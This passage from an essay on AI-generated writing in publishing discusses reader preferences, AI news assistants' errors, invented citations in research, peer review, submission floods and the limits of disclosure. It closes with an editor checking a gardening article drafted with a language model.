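Readers were also poor at telling the stories apart. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that another 905 people read one AI-generated story and one human-written story and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

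These results are about short texts. Lawrence thinks human writers would win every time if the test used 20,000-word novellas. Nobody has run that test, and models have become much better at long texts since he said this. The general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues hardly agreed with one another about quality (0.12 for the fine-tuned passages, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Many of them may have preferred the human passages, even though readers preferred the AI passages on average. Some of the fine-tuned model's success was also due to the writers whose books it was trained on.

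Even if readers clearly preferred a story without knowing its origin, that wouldn't settle what it is worth to them. A blind tasting can show which coffee people like best, but not whether the growers were paid fairly, and a customer may care about both. A reader may likewise want to know how somebody who lived through a war remembers it. *Bot or not* found that participants rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it, regardless of who had. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the same effect across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants.

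The effect of labelling may be smaller than that suggests. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between stories with a human label, an AI label and no label, though with only about 250 readers it could easily have missed a small one. Abel and Johnson found that people who knew a story was AI-generated rated it lower but would give up as much money and time to finish it, so ratings may not show what people will pay for AI fiction.

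Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 trained writers who learned that they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own taste, and some decided that the point of writing is the process and the intention behind it. They may have reached this conclusion partly because it was comforting, but it could still be true.

Which passage readers prefer when they don't know who wrote it is good evidence of how much they enjoy it. But a publisher still shouldn't hide where a passage came from, because some readers care about that and can't find out for themselves. The publisher should tell them if a model wrote a substantial part of the prose, but needn't mention using a spelling checker.

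### News

People read the news to find out what happened, and they can seldom check it. They rely on reporters and editors to do that, so indifference to truth is a serious fault at every stage of producing the news.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. That June and July, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

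The 45% includes problems other than false statements. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* puts the share with major accuracy errors at 20%. Gemini raised the average, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. The assistants were already improving. ASIS reports that an earlier BBC test found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the new study's answers to comparable questions. All four products have changed a great deal since, so these percentages are a poor guide to how they perform now.

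If an assistant makes up a claim and attributes it to the BBC, the reader believes it because the BBC checks its reports. Linking each claim to a report that supports it helps prevent this. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't, since it applies equally to every sentence.

Newspapers can fail in much the same way even when their readers never use a chatbot. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index" that recommended 15 books. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) points out that the first ten didn't exist. One was *Nightshade Market*, a novel attributed to Min Jin Lee, who said she had not written it and would not be writing it. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and hadn't double-checked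 its output.

Any reader, or anyone at either paper, could have exposed the list in a minute by searching for one of the titles. King Features, which sold the papers the supplement, had a strict policy against using AI to create material, but nobody had the job of checking that writers followed it, and it was unclear who there was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* adds that the Sun-Times' owner had not reviewed the section and had not normally reviewed the inserts it bought.

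The cover carried the Sun-Times' name. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) quotes a statement in which the newspaper called it unacceptable that the content was inaccurate, and equally unacceptable that readers weren't told it came from outside the newsroom. The newspaper was right to treat these as separate problems. If the cover had named King Features, readers would have known whom they were trusting, but the content would still have included *Nightshade Market*, a book that doesn't exist.

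### Reference and advice books

A made-up fact in an AI-generated guide to edible mushrooms can kill someone, whereas an AI-generated novel may only waste a reader's afternoon. People buy mushroom guides because they don't know the subject, so they are unlikely to notice errors.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reviews of technical and trade non-fiction on Amazon, notes that buyers find it hard to judge any book's quality before they pay. It cites research which found that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. The second figure depends heavily on the accuracy of the detection software, and it covers books of every kind, including many in which a model may only have tidied the prose.

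Customer reviews are a reasonable check on a dull cookery book, but they work badly for mushroom guides because a mistake has to hurt somebody before a reviewer can report it. A mycologist who can tell the species apart has to read every entry before publication, and the publisher should name that person. The name is more useful to readers than a "written with AI" label, because they can't use that label to judge whether the guide is safe.

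A language model can write good reference text if the facts come from elsewhere. Suppose a publisher has a table of safe cooking temperatures that a food scientist has checked. A model could turn it into two hundred readable entries, and a simple program could compare every number in them with the table. The model's indifference to truth would hardly matter because, like an incurious teacher with good notes, it would be passing on facts that someone else had checked.

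### Research papers and the bullshit citation

Researchers rely on experiments they won't repeat and sources they won't all read. They need the authors to have cared whether the results were right, or at least to have made sure errors would be found. This matters much more than whether the authors wrote every sentence themselves.

Invented references are the easiest fault to count, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles have always been impossible to find, usually because of a formatting error or a gap in the databases, so the paper measured how common this was before ChatGPT and counted only the increase as invented. If five references in a thousand had no match in 2021 and eight have none now, three count as invented, though the method can't identify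 which three.

By this estimate, models had invented 0.39% of the references on the preprint server arXiv by August 2025 and 1.91% of those on SSRN, which hosts papers in law and the social sciences. The estimate for all four collections in 2025 is 146,932 invented references. They are spread across many papers rather than coming mostly from a few frauds. Many papers have one or two among dozens of real references, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them up.

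Another large study found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises research by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet, which identified 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 alone. The methods probably explain most of the gap. Topaz and colleagues had to identify each fake, so they will have missed many, while Zhao and colleagues based their estimate on an unexplained increase, which may include things other than fakes. Both studies found a steep rise. In the Lancet study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

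Studies of single fields show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education, where software flagged 464 suspicious references but the researchers could confirm only 30 as invented. An editor who rejected papers just because the software flagged their references would therefore treat many honest authors unfairly.

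People were citing papers they hadn't read long before language models existed. Easwaran admits in a footnote that he resisted the temptation to cite "a famous book I should have read but have not". He treats citation as a speech act of its own. An author who cites a source normally wants to direct readers to it, and should believe that it says what he suggests. A citation included only to please a referee or to raise a friend's citation count is bullshit because it isn't meant to direct readers to the source. More often, the citation is bullshit because the author suspects that the source says something relevant but has no idea whether it supports him.

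Language models have made the old fault of citing unread work easier to detect. It is almost impossible to catch someone who cites a real book without reading it, but nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. An invented reference is therefore strong evidence of a bullshit citation, though not proof, since a model asked to tidy a bibliography can garble the title of a paper that the author knows well. It is also a reason to check the other references more closely. Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references in papers with invented ones favoured prominent scholars more than those in comparable papers did, as one would expect if a model had picked them too.

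Better search tools will probably reduce the number of invented references, because a system that searches for papers seldom invents them. But these tools won't make anyone read the papers, so a bibliography could soon consist entirely of real papers that neither the author nor the referee has opened.

Journals and arXiv hold human authors responsible for work produced with AI. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work. It asked authors to disclose at submission how they had used AI. The same year, arXiv told authors that they are responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and should report significant use of AI. These rules are sensible, but like King Features' policy, they won't keep false references from being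 published unless somebody checks them.

### Peer review

In peer review, an editor relies on a specialist to read a manuscript and say honestly whether it is sound. A referee who pastes the manuscript into a chatbot and returns the answer unread is bullshitting, even if the answer is good, because he presents it as his own judgement. The editor asked him for his expertise, and could have asked the chatbot herself.

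Human referees are not very good at catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. More than 100 of the papers that Sakai and colleagues identified had passed review for one conference's main programme or companion volume. A program that looks up every reference would check them better than most people. A model can also find real flaws in an argument, as Claude did in Wyatt's draft.

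The medical editors' committee told referees to ask the journal's permission before using AI, partly because a manuscript is confidential. Using AI may also put anonymity at risk. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best models can often name the writer of a text if that writer's work is very familiar to them. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of only 20% of stories by authors it rated moderately familiar, and models almost never identify writers who are entirely unfamiliar to them.

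An editor who suspects that nobody read the manuscript can check whether the referee report would fit another paper in the field. "The authors should discuss the limitations of their sample" fits nearly any paper, while "The control group in the third experiment was two years older" is specific to one manuscript, where the editor can check it. A referee who used a language model should tell the editor what it did, and the editor should pass on to the authors only criticisms that a person is willing to defend.

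### Cheap drafts and crowded desks

The best argument for AI in publishing is that it saves time and money for people who have something to say. A chemist with real results but awkward English used to need a colleague's help or a paid translator. A model now fixes her English for almost nothing, so her readers get a clearer paper and a referee is less likely to think the chemistry is bad because the grammar is.

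But a tool that helps her write a good paper also helps other people write many bad ones. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories, along with about 700 by people, in less than three weeks. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose papers contained invented references had published much less than comparable researchers before 2023 but had caught up by 2025. Their output had grown almost twice as much as other researchers' on arXiv and about three times as much on SSRN. Some of that growth is normal for people early in their careers, so AI can't explain all of it.

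Suppose a magazine gets 300 stories a month, of which 15 are worth printing, and its editor gives each one ten minutes. She reads for 50 hours, or three hours and twenty minutes for every good story she finds. If AI raises the totals to 900 submissions and 20 good stories, she needs 150 hours, or seven and a half for each good story. If she still has only 50 hours, she can give each submission just over three minutes, which will hurt the stories that start quietly.

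More moderation won't necessarily keep up with invented references. Zhao and colleagues report that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those accepted. The moderators were clearly rejecting the right sort of paper, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still ended up in accepted manuscripts.

The volume of AI text also affects readers and other authors. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of its sales, so buyers were responding to the AI text or to something that goes with it. None of the books had a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

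The study also reports that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Some of this growth was inevitable, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so started almost empty. A fairer comparison uses each book's first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight when counting only books without any AI text. That fits the complaint that AI books are crowding out the rest, though other changes in the market could have contributed.

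A ban on AI would be a poor remedy, because it would stop the chemist and miss many of the people it was aimed at. Detectors are good at recognising ordinary AI prose, but one that caught 97% of the prompted passages in the experiment with trained writers caught only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Limiting each author to, for example, two submissions a year would not hinder the chemist, but it would stop the person with twenty papers unless he used false names. Looking up every reference before a referee sees the paper would also save time, as long as a person checked any that appeared to be fake.

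### What disclosure can and can't cure

Disclosure fully solves the problem when the only thing wrong with a text is that readers are mistaken about where it came from. A reader who knows that a model wrote most of a romance novel can choose whether to buy it and has no grounds for complaint. The same is true of a politician's newsletter, as long as the politician stands by what it says.

Disclosure doesn't correct a false statement or replace a missing check. If the health charity had printed "written by a chatbot and not checked" on its fever leaflet, it would have stopped deceiving parents, but it would still have told them the wrong dose. Such a warning leaves the checking to the people least able to do it. Disclosure also doesn't help an editor with 900 stories to read.

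*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a gap between readers, who expect writers to disclose AI use, and writers, who tend not to. If an AI label lowers a story's ratings, writers have a reason to keep quiet. Suspicion can hurt them more, since Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) mentions authors who lost book deals or had books withdrawn after accusations of using AI. A yes-or-no label gives writers more reason to hide AI use, because it puts the chemist in the same category as someone who typed one sentence and published the result. Stating what the model did and who checked it is fairer and more useful.

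### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a gardening magazine receives an article called "Ten Plants for a Garden with a Dog". The author, Inês, runs a plant nursery and grew up speaking Portuguese. She says in her covering letter that a language model wrote the draft from her notes and that she then revised it.

The editor first considers the article's purpose. Readers will use it to decide what to plant, so they need the list to be right. They also want to hear from someone who has gardened with a dog, since otherwise they would look the plants up themselves. Both matter much more than elegant prose.

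He then marks the claims that matter and decides who can check each one.

| Claim | If it is wrong | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten plants are safe for dogs | A dog could die | A vet | Nine are safe, but azaleas are poisonous |
| Camellias like acid soil | A shrub does badly | The editor | True |
| A 2021 study found that most plant poisonings happen in spring | Readers worry at the wrong time of year | The editor, by looking for the study | The study doesn't exist |
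| Inês's spaniel was ill after digging up tulip bulbs | Readers have trusted a made-up story | Only Inês knows | She describes it convincingly on the phone |

The vet charges £80 to check the list, which is worth it because treating one poisoned dog would cost its owner more. She lets the magazine print her name, which gives her a reason to read the list carefully and gives readers someone to hold responsible for any mistakes.

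When the editor asks about the study, Inês says that the model supplied it and she never looked it up. That was careless, so he rechecks every other claim that she couldn't have known from her own work. But she told him the truth, which matters because he has to take her word about the spaniel. If she had claimed to have read the study, he should have turned the article down, because no vet can check whether an author is honest.

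He cuts the azaleas and the study, and changes the title to "Nine Plants". In a note under the article, he says that Inês wrote it with the help of a language model and that the vet, whom he names, checked the list of plants. The note satisfies readers who care how the article was written and gives dog owners a reason to trust it. If the vet can't look at the list before the deadline, he holds the article for the next issue.
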